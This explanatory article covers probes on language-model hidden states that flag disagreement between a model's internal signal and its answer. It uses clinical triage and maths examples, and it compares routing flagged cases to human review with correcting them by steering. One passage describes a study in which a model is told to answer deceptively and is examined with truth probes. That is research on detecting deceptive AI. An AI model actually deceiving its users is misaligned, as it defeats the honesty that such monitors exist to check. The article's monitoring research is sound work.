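# Using disagreement between a model's internal state and its output to trigger abstention and human review

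## What is being compared, and how a flag is judged

A large language model turns text into an answer through many layers of arithmetic, each of which produces long lists of numbers. Those numbers sometimes carry information that the written answer contradicts. Researchers can train small classifiers to extract this information, and a developer can then compare it with the answer. When the two conflict, the developer can withhold the answer and ask a person to review it, try to change the answer automatically, or ignore the conflict and judge the answer from the model's output alone.

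Suppose a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant writes to her clinic that she has had a bad headache since yesterday and keeps seeing spots. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The language model that sorts the clinic's messages writes "routine", but a classifier attached to one of the model's inner layers puts the probability of an emergency at 90%. This is an internal-output disagreement, meaning that the classifier's reading contradicts the answer or the confidence that the model expresses. Withholding the model's answer is called abstention, and passing the message to a nurse is called escalation.

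### Hidden states and probes

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran this model on 400 short patient cases that physicians had labelled. Of these, 144 contained a hazard that needed attention and 256 were benign. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each case's input tokens, which gave one list of 3,584 numbers per layer for each case.

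A probe is a small classifier trained on such lists while the model itself stays unchanged. The usual choice is logistic regression. If h is the hidden state, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term w · h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, b is a constant, and σ converts w · h + b into a probability p. Training sets the weights so that p is high for the labelled hazards and low for the benign cases.

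With 3,584 weights and 400 cases, a probe can easily memorise its examples, so only its performance on cases held out of training counts. Basu and colleagues penalised large weights and used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the cases into five parts and scoring each part with a probe trained on the other four. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hazard receives a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). It ranged from 0.954 to 0.982 across the layers. Quoting the best layer slightly overstates the probe's performance, because the same cases are used to choose the layer and to score it. The choice of layer cannot matter much in this triage study, since even the worst layer reached 0.954. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) avoided the problem by fitting the probe on one third of the trials,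 choosing the layer on another third and reporting results on the rest.

Part of the 0.982 AUROC may reflect how the cases were written, which could be a bigger problem. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A rule that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would already reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Cross-validation on the same mix of cases would not reveal the problem.

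### Decodable information and used information

A high score on held-out cases means that the information is decodable, that is, a weighted sum of the hidden state can recover it. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, though Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, thought early work had largely assumed so. A hidden state can contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which an earlier step produced and no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the parts of the image that held the objects, but those parts had no causal influence on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same parts did influence the answer, but probes could decode the count from them only weakly.

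*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found only partial overlap between what a truth probe measured in a language model and what changed the model's answers. The team told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a truth probe that other researchers had developed. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into thousands of simpler features, they ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of answers, against 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. In a stricter test, which ranked features on half the data and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed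 to 12% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%.

Steering changes hidden states during generation in order to change the output, so it needs a direction that later layers act on. A flag can be useful even when the model never uses the information the probe reads, as long as the probe's reading correlates with the true label on new cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network are causally linked to a concept, but a flag does not require such a link.

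Basu and colleagues describe their result as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. But in each round of cross-validation, the probe learned from about 320 physician labels that the model was never given. The probe may therefore have learned part of the triage skill from those labels, using features that the model computes for other purposes.

### Three kinds of gap

In the clinic example, the classifier is a task probe, which predicts the right answer to the case. When it disagrees with the model, it gives the reviewer a specific alternative to check, such as "emergency" instead of "routine". The comparison also depends on how the model's answer is read. Qwen answered in free text, and Basu and colleagues searched its responses for keywords to decide whether it had recognised a hazard. Their first keyword list gave a detection rate of 45%. It tended to miss advice in the third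 person, such as a suggestion to contact the patient's healthcare provider, and a refined list raised the rate to 73%. About 40 of the 144 hazards were therefore counted as missed under the first list but as recognised under the second. A clinic that used the first list to flag disagreements would have sent its nurses many cases in which the probe and the model agreed.

A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right. Its prediction is compared with the confidence the model states, or with another measure of confidence taken from the output, such as token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared a correctness probe with the stated confidence of a model trained to forecast news events. When the model gave its answer a probability of about 93%, the answer was right 70% of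 the time, and at 75% it was right only 44% of the time. The probe's probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies. Disagreement of this kind is a matter of degree, and it gives a reviewer reason to trust the answer less without indicating what the right answer is.

There is some evidence that stated confidence and accuracy are also separate inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe for each and found that the probes' weights were almost perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so the finding suggests that the two have little to do with each other in the hidden state, not that they are opposed.

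The remaining kind of probe detects a fault in the input. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five small models multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted a wrong intermediate result into some of them. A probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, while the ordinary (non-reasoning) models answered without expressing doubt. But the probe was nearly useless for identifying wrong answers. Among the corrupted problems, it scored between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance, at picking out those where the corruption had spoiled an answer the model otherwise got right. The ordinary models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, and the corruption lowered their accuracy by 4 to 8 points, so most of their errors had other causes.

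Older research on classifiers that can decline to answer makes a similar distinction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection, for cases that lie between the possible answers, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the classifier's training data. A probe for corrupted input is closer to novelty rejection. Such a probe may justify asking the patient to resend the message or checking a document for errors, but its AUROC doesn't show how well it detects wrong answers.

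### A score for disagreement

For a task probe, Ravulapalli and colleagues turned agreement and disagreement into a single number, the signed disagreement score. It takes the probability that the probe gives to its own preferred answer and attaches a sign:

c = +(probe confidence) if probe and output agree, and c = −(probe confidence) if they differ.

The message about the headache has a hazard probability of 90% and was answered "routine", so it scores −0.90. A second message was also answered "routine", but its hazard probability is 20%. The more likely answer according to the probe is therefore "routine", with a confidence of 80%. This matches the output, so the score is +0.80.

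When there are only two possible answers, the score for messages that the model called routine falls as the probe's hazard probability rises. Sorting those messages from lowest to highest score therefore gives the same order as sorting them from highest to lowest hazard probability. The score changes sign at 50%, where the probe's favoured answer switches, but a clinic can set its review threshold elsewhere.

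### Measuring errors and workload

A selective prediction system answers only when a risk score falls below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers without review, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The counts from the triage study, using the original keyword method, show how these measures relate to the ones doctors use for diagnostic tests.

| Source of the cases | Hazard, answered "urgent" | Hazard, answered "routine" | Benign, answered "urgent" | Benign, answered "routine" |
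|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician (200) | 62 | 70 | 22 | 46 |
| Real patient messages (200) | 3 | 9 | 18 | 170 |
| All (400) | 65 | 79 | 40 | 216 |

Sensitivity is the share of hazards that the model catches, here 65 of 144 (45%). Specificity is the share of benign cases that it does not call urgent, here 216 of 256 (84%). Positive predictive value is the share of "urgent" answers that are right, here 65 of 105 (62%). Among the real messages it was 3 of 21 (14%), so a nurse would open seven flagged messages to find one hazard. Most of that drop comes from the rarity of hazards in real traffic. If sensitivity and specificity stayed at their overall values and the share of hazards fell from 36% to the 6% found in the real messages, positive predictive value would fall from 62% to about 16%. A flag will nearly always have a higher positive predictive value on a balanced benchmark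 than in a clinic.

Suppose the clinic sends every "urgent" answer to a nurse and lets every "routine" answer go out. On the real messages, coverage is 179 of 200, or about 90%, and selective risk is 9 of 179, or 5%. Over all 400 cases, coverage is 74% and selective risk is 27%. Reviewing more cases lowers coverage and, if the risk score is any good, lowers selective risk too. The two figures should be reported together, because a system can reach almost any error rate by answering very little. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one Claude model questioned another about graduate-level science problems. The answers that stayed the same after questioning made up 77% of the total and were right 84.2% of the time, so selective risk was 15.8% at 77% coverage.

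AUROC describes the whole ranking without fixing a threshold, which makes it easy to misread. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the probe's AUROC of 98.2% and the output's sensitivity of 45.1%, but these are different quantities. For a plain yes-or-no answer, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is about 0.65 for Qwen's output. The probe's AUROC is 0.98, so the gap is 33 points. That is still wide, but it doesn't yet allow for the better reading of the answers or the two styles of writing in the data.

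A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a low error rate among released answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about strict safety targets. AUROC averages over every pairing of a good case with a bad one, but selective risk at a strict threshold depends on the few bad cases that the score ranks among the safest, and these hardly affect the average.

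Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a probe is well calibrated, about one in five of the messages to which it gives a 20% probability of hazard will contain one. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the difference between the stated and observed rates in each bin, and averages these differences, giving fuller bins more weight. A score can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. If a developer halves every probability from a calibrated probe, the order of the cases and the AUROC stay the same, but the probabilities become too low. Sarfati and colleagues found that their probe and the model's stated confidence ranked forecasts about equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093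 for stated confidence. A clinic could use either kind of score to pick the riskiest tenth of its messages for review, but it would need the calibrated one to weigh the risk in a message against the time a nurse would spend reviewing it.

### What a missed hazard costs

The rule for weighing the two goes back to Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best policy for a classifier that may reject a case. For triage the derivation takes two lines. Let p be the probability that a message answered "routine" contains a hazard, C the cost of missing a hazard, and r the cost of a review. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of p × C. Reviewing it costs r, if the reviewer always catches the hazard. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

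p × C > r, or equivalently p > r / C.

If a missed hazard costs 100 times as much as a review (C = 100, r = 1), the threshold is 1%. Methods that model the reviewer also adjust for the reviewer's mistakes. If a nurse catches 80% of the hazards she sees, the threshold rises to 1.25%.

The textbook version treats both kinds of error as equally costly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of any error at 1 and the cost of rejection at c, so the classifier rejects a case when the probability of the positive class lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers only when that probability is above 80% or below 20%. Triage needs a separate threshold for each answer, because a needless appointment costs far less than a missed emergency. If a false alarm costs 2 on the same scale, an "urgent" answer needs review only when the probability of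 a hazard is below 50%.

The rule's weak point is the probability p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimates do make it suboptimal. Still, an inexact estimate leads to the right decision as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. If a clinic's threshold is 1%, a probe that gives 60% when the true probability is 90% doesn't change the decision, but one that gives 0.5% when the true probability is 2% does. The usual calibration figures show little about probabilities this low. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, used ten bins of equal width, a common choice that puts every probability from 0 to 10% in the same bin. Some procedures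 choose a threshold on separate data and guarantee an error rate under stated assumptions, without relying on the probe's probabilities being right.

The rule also changes how much disagreement should trigger a review. Flagging an answer only when the probe favours "emergency" and the model writes "routine" amounts to a hazard-probability threshold of 50%. This would be the right threshold if a missed hazard were only twice as bad as a review, but for most triage it is much too high. The message with a hazard probability of 20% scores +0.80, so the probe and the model agree that it is routine, but releasing the answer has an expected loss of 20, against 1 for a review. At a threshold of 1%, the clinic should review every "routine" answer with a score below +0.99.

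Of the 179 real messages that Qwen called routine in the triage study, nine contained hazards. Nine is a small sample, but it puts the average risk at 5% before using the probe, five times the threshold. At these costs, releasing all 179 answers would cost 900, while reviewing them all would cost 179. A clinic with this level of risk should review every "routine" answer by default and use the probe to decide which ones may skip review. If the probe cleared 100 of them, the clinic would save 100 in reviews, but a single hazard among those 100 would cancel the saving.

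## The case for flagging the answer instead of correcting it

Several research teams found errors much easier to detect inside a model than to repair, and they advise against relying on software to correct the answers a probe flags. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to steer seven models away from their factual errors and corrected none, although probes detected the errors better than chance in the larger models. They conclude that a system which detects errors this way also needs a plan for flagged cases, such as abstaining or looking the answer up. In triage, when a probe flags a "routine" answer as probably wrong, the natural plan is to hand the case to a person, even though automatic correction would spare the nurse work.

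Flagging needs only a score that tends to be higher for wrong answers, while correction has to fix wrong answers without spoiling right ones. An unnecessary flag wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time, though many of them can overwhelm a clinic, whereas a bad correction turns a right answer into a wrong one that nobody checks. A probe that has only learned which cases are hard can still help a nurse decide which cases to check, but it doesn't help the model find the right answer.

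### Early work on hidden knowledge

Much of the current interest goes back to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), in which Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. They trained their probe without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so the probe should give the two opposite values. Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifiers with labels in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Roy and colleagues report that these classifiers separated true from false statements more accurately than the model's output probabilities did. Azaria and Mitchell's title overstates the evidence, since a classifier can detect information that the model never uses.

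In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied errors in ordinary free-text answers, using four models and ten datasets. They found that how well a probe detected errors depended heavily on which token it read. The best place was the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe at the answer had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.75 for the best of the main measures based on output probabilities.

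The team then drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions. The largest gains came where the model showed no preference for the right answer, so the probe could often identify an answer that the model seldom wrote. Orgad and colleagues present this as a diagnosis rather than a remedy, but the method did improve accuracy, which counts against any claim that internal signals can never correct errors. Their probes rarely did better than output probabilities on tasks that needed a different skill, so they recommend caution with general-purpose error detectors. They still think that probes built for one task could be valuable in medicine and law.

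### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu and colleagues tested both halves of the argument on triage. By their original keyword count, Qwen missed 79 of the 144 hazards and caught 65, while the best probe, at layer 23, separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. A second model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, missed 93. The team tried four methods of correcting the misses and counted how many previously caught hazards each method lost.

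Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and a user can overwrite how active each one is, from 0 to 1. For each case, the team chose 20 concepts associated with the type of hazard and set them to a fixed value. The method worked best when that value was zero, which is hard to reconcile with the idea behind it because zero switches the hazard concepts off. Even then, it corrected only 17 of 85 missed hazards, fewer than switching off randomly chosen concepts did.

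The second method used a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen. It found 3,695 features that differed between hazards and benign cases. The team held the 20 most relevant features at their average level in caught hazards, and then at twice that level.

The third method was activation patching. The team subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for caught ones, then added this direction to the model's hidden state at layer 22 while it generated its answer. The fourth method, truthfulness separator vector (TSV) steering, does the same one layer later, so it is closer to a repeat of the third than to an independent test. Both methods multiply the direction by a strength setting.

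| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: TSV steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
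| Qwen: TSV steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling counts cover only physician-written cases. The best result, TSV steering at strength 10, still left 60 of the 79 hazards uncorrected. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, steering in a random direction lost six more hazards than it corrected, while TSV steering corrected ten more than it lost, so the TSV direction probably carries some relevant information.

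Basu and colleagues suggest that a probe could instead act as an independent safety monitor, flagging likely errors for human review. They leave this to future work, and neither the paper nor its appendix tests it, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The layer-23 probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, so it got 15 wrong. Even if all 15 were among the 79 hazards that Qwen missed, the probe would have flagged the other 64, more than three times as many as the best steering corrected. It would also have raised at most 15 false alarms among the 256 benign cases.

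### Problems with the steering comparison

This estimate makes flagging look far better than steering, but the study didn't steer along the direction its best probe found, which separates hazards from benign cases. It used the TSV, which separates hazards that Qwen caught from hazards it missed (AUROC 0.814) and has a cosine similarity of only 0.50 to the hazard direction. The TSV's failure therefore doesn't show how well steering along the probe's direction would have worked.

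The quality of a direction may matter a lot. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports directions from three models, with probe scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing either of the weaker two did not change the model's behaviour, although the weakest was statistically significant. Removing the strongest lowered the rate at which the model flipped its answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a cut-off, but they illustrate how a probing paper and a steering paper can reach opposite conclusions when their directions differ in quality.

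The keyword count is a bigger difficulty. At least 40 of the 79 hazards that Qwen "missed" count as caught under the refined list, which reduces the headline gap from 53 points to 25. Basu and colleagues argue that the keyword problem doesn't bias the steering results because it affects steered and unsteered answers alike. But they also used the original counts to build the steering direction, so the direction may partly reflect differences in wording, such as "call your doctor" versus "contact the patient's healthcare provider".

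Some of the small effects may not come from steering. The team took its baseline from randomly sampled answers, then ran activation patching and TSV steering with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The steering results use the same 79 missed and 65 caught hazards as the sampled baseline. If the team didn't also rerun the unsteered model with greedy decoding, some answers would have changed because of the switch in decoding, not steering. That would fit the results at strength 1, where both methods and the random direction corrected exactly as many hazards as they lost.

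The exact zeros for the autoencoder are also hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the change, but an intervention that never took effect would produce the same zeros. The study has no positive control for this method, such as a behaviour that steering can reliably change. The zero that Roy and colleagues report is similarly puzzling, because they repeated their test with randomly sampled answers and a few wrong answers should have come out right by chance.

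The results probably make steering look better than it is, because they cover only the 144 hazards and leave out the 256 benign cases. A method that made Qwen answer "urgent" to everything would get a perfect score on this measure, correcting all 79 missed hazards and losing none of the 65 caught ones, but it would be useless in a clinic. The 19 corrections at strength 10 might therefore have come with many new false alarms.

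### What the triage probe learned

The case for a monitor depends on the probe, and the mix of cases casts doubt on its AUROC too. Hazards make up 66% of the physician-written cases but only 6% of the real messages. Calling every written case a hazard and every real message benign would catch 132 of the 144 hazards and clear 188 of the 256 benign cases, which gives a source-only classifier its AUROC of about 0.83:

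AUROC = (132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83.

Basu and colleagues don't report a separate AUROC for each source, which would show how much of the 0.982 comes from this shortcut. The probe's accuracy provides some evidence. The source-only classifier would get 320 of the 400 cases right, and the probe got 385. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were among the 200 written cases, it would have classified 185 of those correctly, while calling them all hazards would get only 132 right. The probe must therefore have learned something beyond the source, at least for the written cases.

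The same reasoning does not give that assurance for real messages. The guaranteed minimum is again 185 correct out of 200, but calling every real message benign would be right about 188. Qwen missed nine hazards among the real messages, and the probe's 15 errors could include all nine. In the worst case, a monitor that flagged 64 of the 79 missed hazards overall would flag none of those in real patients' messages.

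Beyond the source, the probe may have learned mostly vocabulary. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer the team tested, before the model has done much processing. The team averaged the hidden states over all the words of a message, and at that depth the average mainly reflects which words the message contains. A simple classifier based on word counts might do nearly as well without access to the model. The arithmetic study by Goel and colleagues included a check against this. They also probed the last token alone, which gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at the input layer, so whatever their probe detected at that token in deeper layers had to come from the model's computation.

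Other work suggests that the finding isn't just due to mixing two sources. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) used 60 clinical cases from a single collection, 28 of which could count as emergencies. In three other models, probes on the case description detected emergencies with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00, whether the model had to answer in free text or choose a letter. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its letter. This fits the idea that some information is lost before the answer, although emergencies in this collection may also have distinctive vocabulary.

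Sometimes the mismatch is visible without a probe. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested frontier models on cancer cases and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) describes models that answer from retrieved documents, acknowledge in writing that the documents conflict, and still give an unsafe answer. A program that compares the written reasoning with the decision could flag many of these cases.

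### Errors in mathematical reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for errors that the text doesn't reveal. They asked models to solve mathematics problems step by step, trained a correctness probe on 100 problems and tested it on 200 others. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe clearly outperformed the alternatives:

| Signal | AUROC | Extra cost |
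|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | 0.953 | One pass through the model |
| Self-consistency (agreement among five answers) | 0.823 | Five generated answers |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.721 | One query |
| Label-free probe of Burns and colleagues | 0.718 | One pass through the model |
| Token probabilities | 0.676 | None |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 | One query |

Stated confidence did poorly because the model nearly always reported high confidence. On a scale of 1 to 5, it rated its correct solutions 4.87 on average and its wrong ones 4.55. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the model's stated confidence was at least 4 while the probe put the chance of an error above 50%, which is the kind of disagreement a flag is meant to catch.

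After only the first step of a solution, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.787. A classifier given only the words of that step reached 0.590, so the wording offered little help. The triage study does not include a similar comparison.

The probe's results were much weaker on other models. Its AUROC on new problems was 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.811 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on new problems. The probe scored above 0.95 for the 32B and 72B models, but only in cross-validation on the 100 training problems, and it scored only 0.762 for the 14B model in cross-validation. The comparison with self-consistency covers only the 3B model, on which the probe did best. In a separate analysis of 89 solutions from that model, the probe's AUROC on the full solution was 0.80, slightly below self-consistency's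 0.823 on the larger test set.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the dip at 7B and 14B to the way these models were trained, but the limit on solution length may explain it instead. Their 72B model solved only 33% of the problems, against 53% for the 3B model, although one would expect the larger model to do better. The team capped step-by-step solutions at 512 tokens, so longer ones may have been cut off before reaching an answer. A probe that reads the last token could easily recognise an unfinished solution without detecting any mistake in the reasoning. The team found no significant difference in length between right and wrong solutions from the 3B model, which counts against this explanation for that model, but the 72B model's low score remains unexplained.

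The team tried four ways of using the signal to repair errors.

For steering, the researchers removed the probe's own direction from the hidden states during generation. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to 56% at best and fell to 47% at the highest steering strength. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64%.

When choosing among 12 solutions per problem from the 3B model, the probe was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote and 56% for a random choice. At least one of the 12 was right for 88% of the problems. On the 7B model, the probe (70%) did slightly worse than a random choice (72%).

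Asking the models to retry every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points on both. Asking them to retry only the problems they had actually got wrong raised it by 1 point.

Copying hidden states from a correct solution into an incorrect one lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the two states equally lowered it to zero.

The retry result is the best evidence here for involving a person. The researchers used the true answers to decide which problems to retry, so the trigger was perfect, yet accuracy barely changed. A better probe would therefore have made almost no difference. A flagged problem has to go to someone, or something, better at solving it than the model that failed.

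The probe may be poor at choosing between solutions because it mostly measures how hard a problem is. An AUROC of 0.95 describes ranking across different problems, which vary in difficulty. To choose between solutions to the same problem, the probe has to distinguish good attempts from bad ones when the difficulty is identical. On 18 problems that the 3B model solved on some attempts and not on others, the probe's average error score was 0.481 for wrong attempts and 0.278 for right ones. With the 14B model, the two averages were almost the same, at 0.502 and 0.454. A probe that mostly measures difficulty can still help a review system, since a second opinion is most useful on hard problems.

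Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", and compare the probe to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. However, when they subtracted the error direction from the hidden states in one version of their last experiment, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. The percentages would fit a sample of about 15 problems, so the gain may be only two problems. Their appendix lists a threshold for routing the riskiest cases elsewhere, but the paper reports no result from doing so.

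### Steering and abstention on the same questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) directly compares using the signal to flag answers with using it to correct them, on the same model (Llama-3.1-8B) and the same 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions. The study focuses on questions that the model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. These should be good candidates for correction, since the model can evidently reach the right answer.

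None of 29 steering set-ups reliably improved accuracy, and steering along the direction common to all error types lowered it by 12.1 points. In the three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, so the interventions were strong enough to matter. The same code could change how often the model refused requests, so the software was not at fault. Steering probably failed because about 88% of the direction for these errors coincided with the general difference between right and wrong answers, so steering along it also disturbed the computation behind the right ones. A small trained network, which can make more flexible changes than adding a fixed direction, did raise accuracy by 2.8 points.

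Liu then used a correctness probe to withhold answers. Withholding the 40% with the lowest scores raised accuracy among the rest from 66.8% to 72.3%, a modest gain where steering had produced none. The probe's AUROC on the test questions was only 0.610, and more than a quarter of the released answers were still wrong. The accuracy figures imply that about 41% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 33% of all answers, so a reviewer who worked through the withheld answers would find errors only slightly faster than one who picked answers at random. Agreement among ten answers ranked errors much better, with an AUROC of 0.804, but required ten times as much generation.

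### The cost of running a probe

The probe itself adds almost no computation. Qwen2.5-7B performs roughly seven billion multiplications per token, while a probe on one of its layers adds 3,584 for the whole case. If the developer saves the hidden states while the model is running, the probe doesn't require a second pass. The probe can also be applied before the model generates any text, so a system could send a case to a person without generating an answer. Roy and colleagues consider this the main advantage of probes, since the model's confidence in its output ranked errors better than the probe did in all their larger models. However, their early signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B.

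Labels can be harder to obtain outside mathematics. Yuan and colleagues needed only 20 problems to reach an AUROC of 0.956 in cross-validation, but these were mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. For the triage study, three physicians labelled each of the 400 cases and settled their disagreements by consensus. The developer also needs access to the model's hidden states, which means using an open model or persuading the provider to run the probe.

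A new version of a model doesn't always require a new probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four families of models. Probes trained on the original model worked about as well on two of its successors, although the relevant direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. Some AI developers already use probes to screen live traffic for misuse, which suggests that the computation required is no great obstacle. But screening for misuse is a different task from finding wrong answers, and it also produces false alarms. On an independent set of prompts, the paper's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

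## The case for correcting the answer automatically

If a probe can read the right answer from the model's hidden state, sending the case to a nurse discards that answer and keeps the patient waiting. In the triage study, Qwen labelled 281 of the 400 cases correctly and the best probe 385, so replacing Qwen's label with the probe's would have raised accuracy from 70% to 96% without taking up any nurse's time. That probe may partly have learned to tell invented messages from real ones, but any probe that beat the model on real messages would support the same argument.

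Replacing the label doesn't change the rest of the answer, so if the model has also written the patient a reassuring reply, that reply stays the same. Steering is meant to solve this by changing the hidden state early enough for the model to write the right reply.

### How steering works

Several later studies build on a method that Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and proceeded in four steps:

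1. They ran the model on 5,918 question-answer pairs with known labels, true or false. At the last token they recorded the output of every attention head, a component that moves information between tokens.
2. They trained one probe per head and kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. The best probe was right on 83% of held-out pairs.
3. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average output for false answers from the average for true ones. The result is a direction, θ.
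4. While the model generated a new answer, they shifted each head's output x along its direction at every token: x′ = x + ασθ. Here σ is the usual spread of outputs along that direction and α sets the strength.

Steering raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5% to 43.5%, and that of Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. But LLaMA-7B scored higher, at 49.5%, when it was instead shown a few example questions with good answers. Stronger steering also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but unhelpful. Steering with the same directions raised accuracy on three other benchmarks by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

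Li and colleagues also tried steering along the probe's own weights, which helped much less than steering along the difference between averages. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports the same pattern in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A good probe gives little weight to directions along which cases of the same class vary widely. This helps it classify, but it also tilts the probe away from the line that joins the two averages. The tilt could partly explain why steering failed for Yuan and colleagues, who removed the probe's own direction, but not why it failed for Basu and colleagues or Roy and colleagues, who used differences between averages.

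Steering a model towards "I don't know" is easier than steering it towards the right answer. On a set of factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors that the model seldom repeated when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors that it repeated consistently. The method therefore mostly caught errors that repeated sampling would have exposed anyway.

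### Errors with a readable right answer

The best evidence for automatic correction comes from Ravulapalli and colleagues, who gave models a look-up task. Each prompt lists eight pairs of a noun and an action, such as "driver: wait", then 64 random tokens, then a question asking for the action paired with one of the nouns. The team drew new pairs for every trial so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, running 600 trials three times on each.

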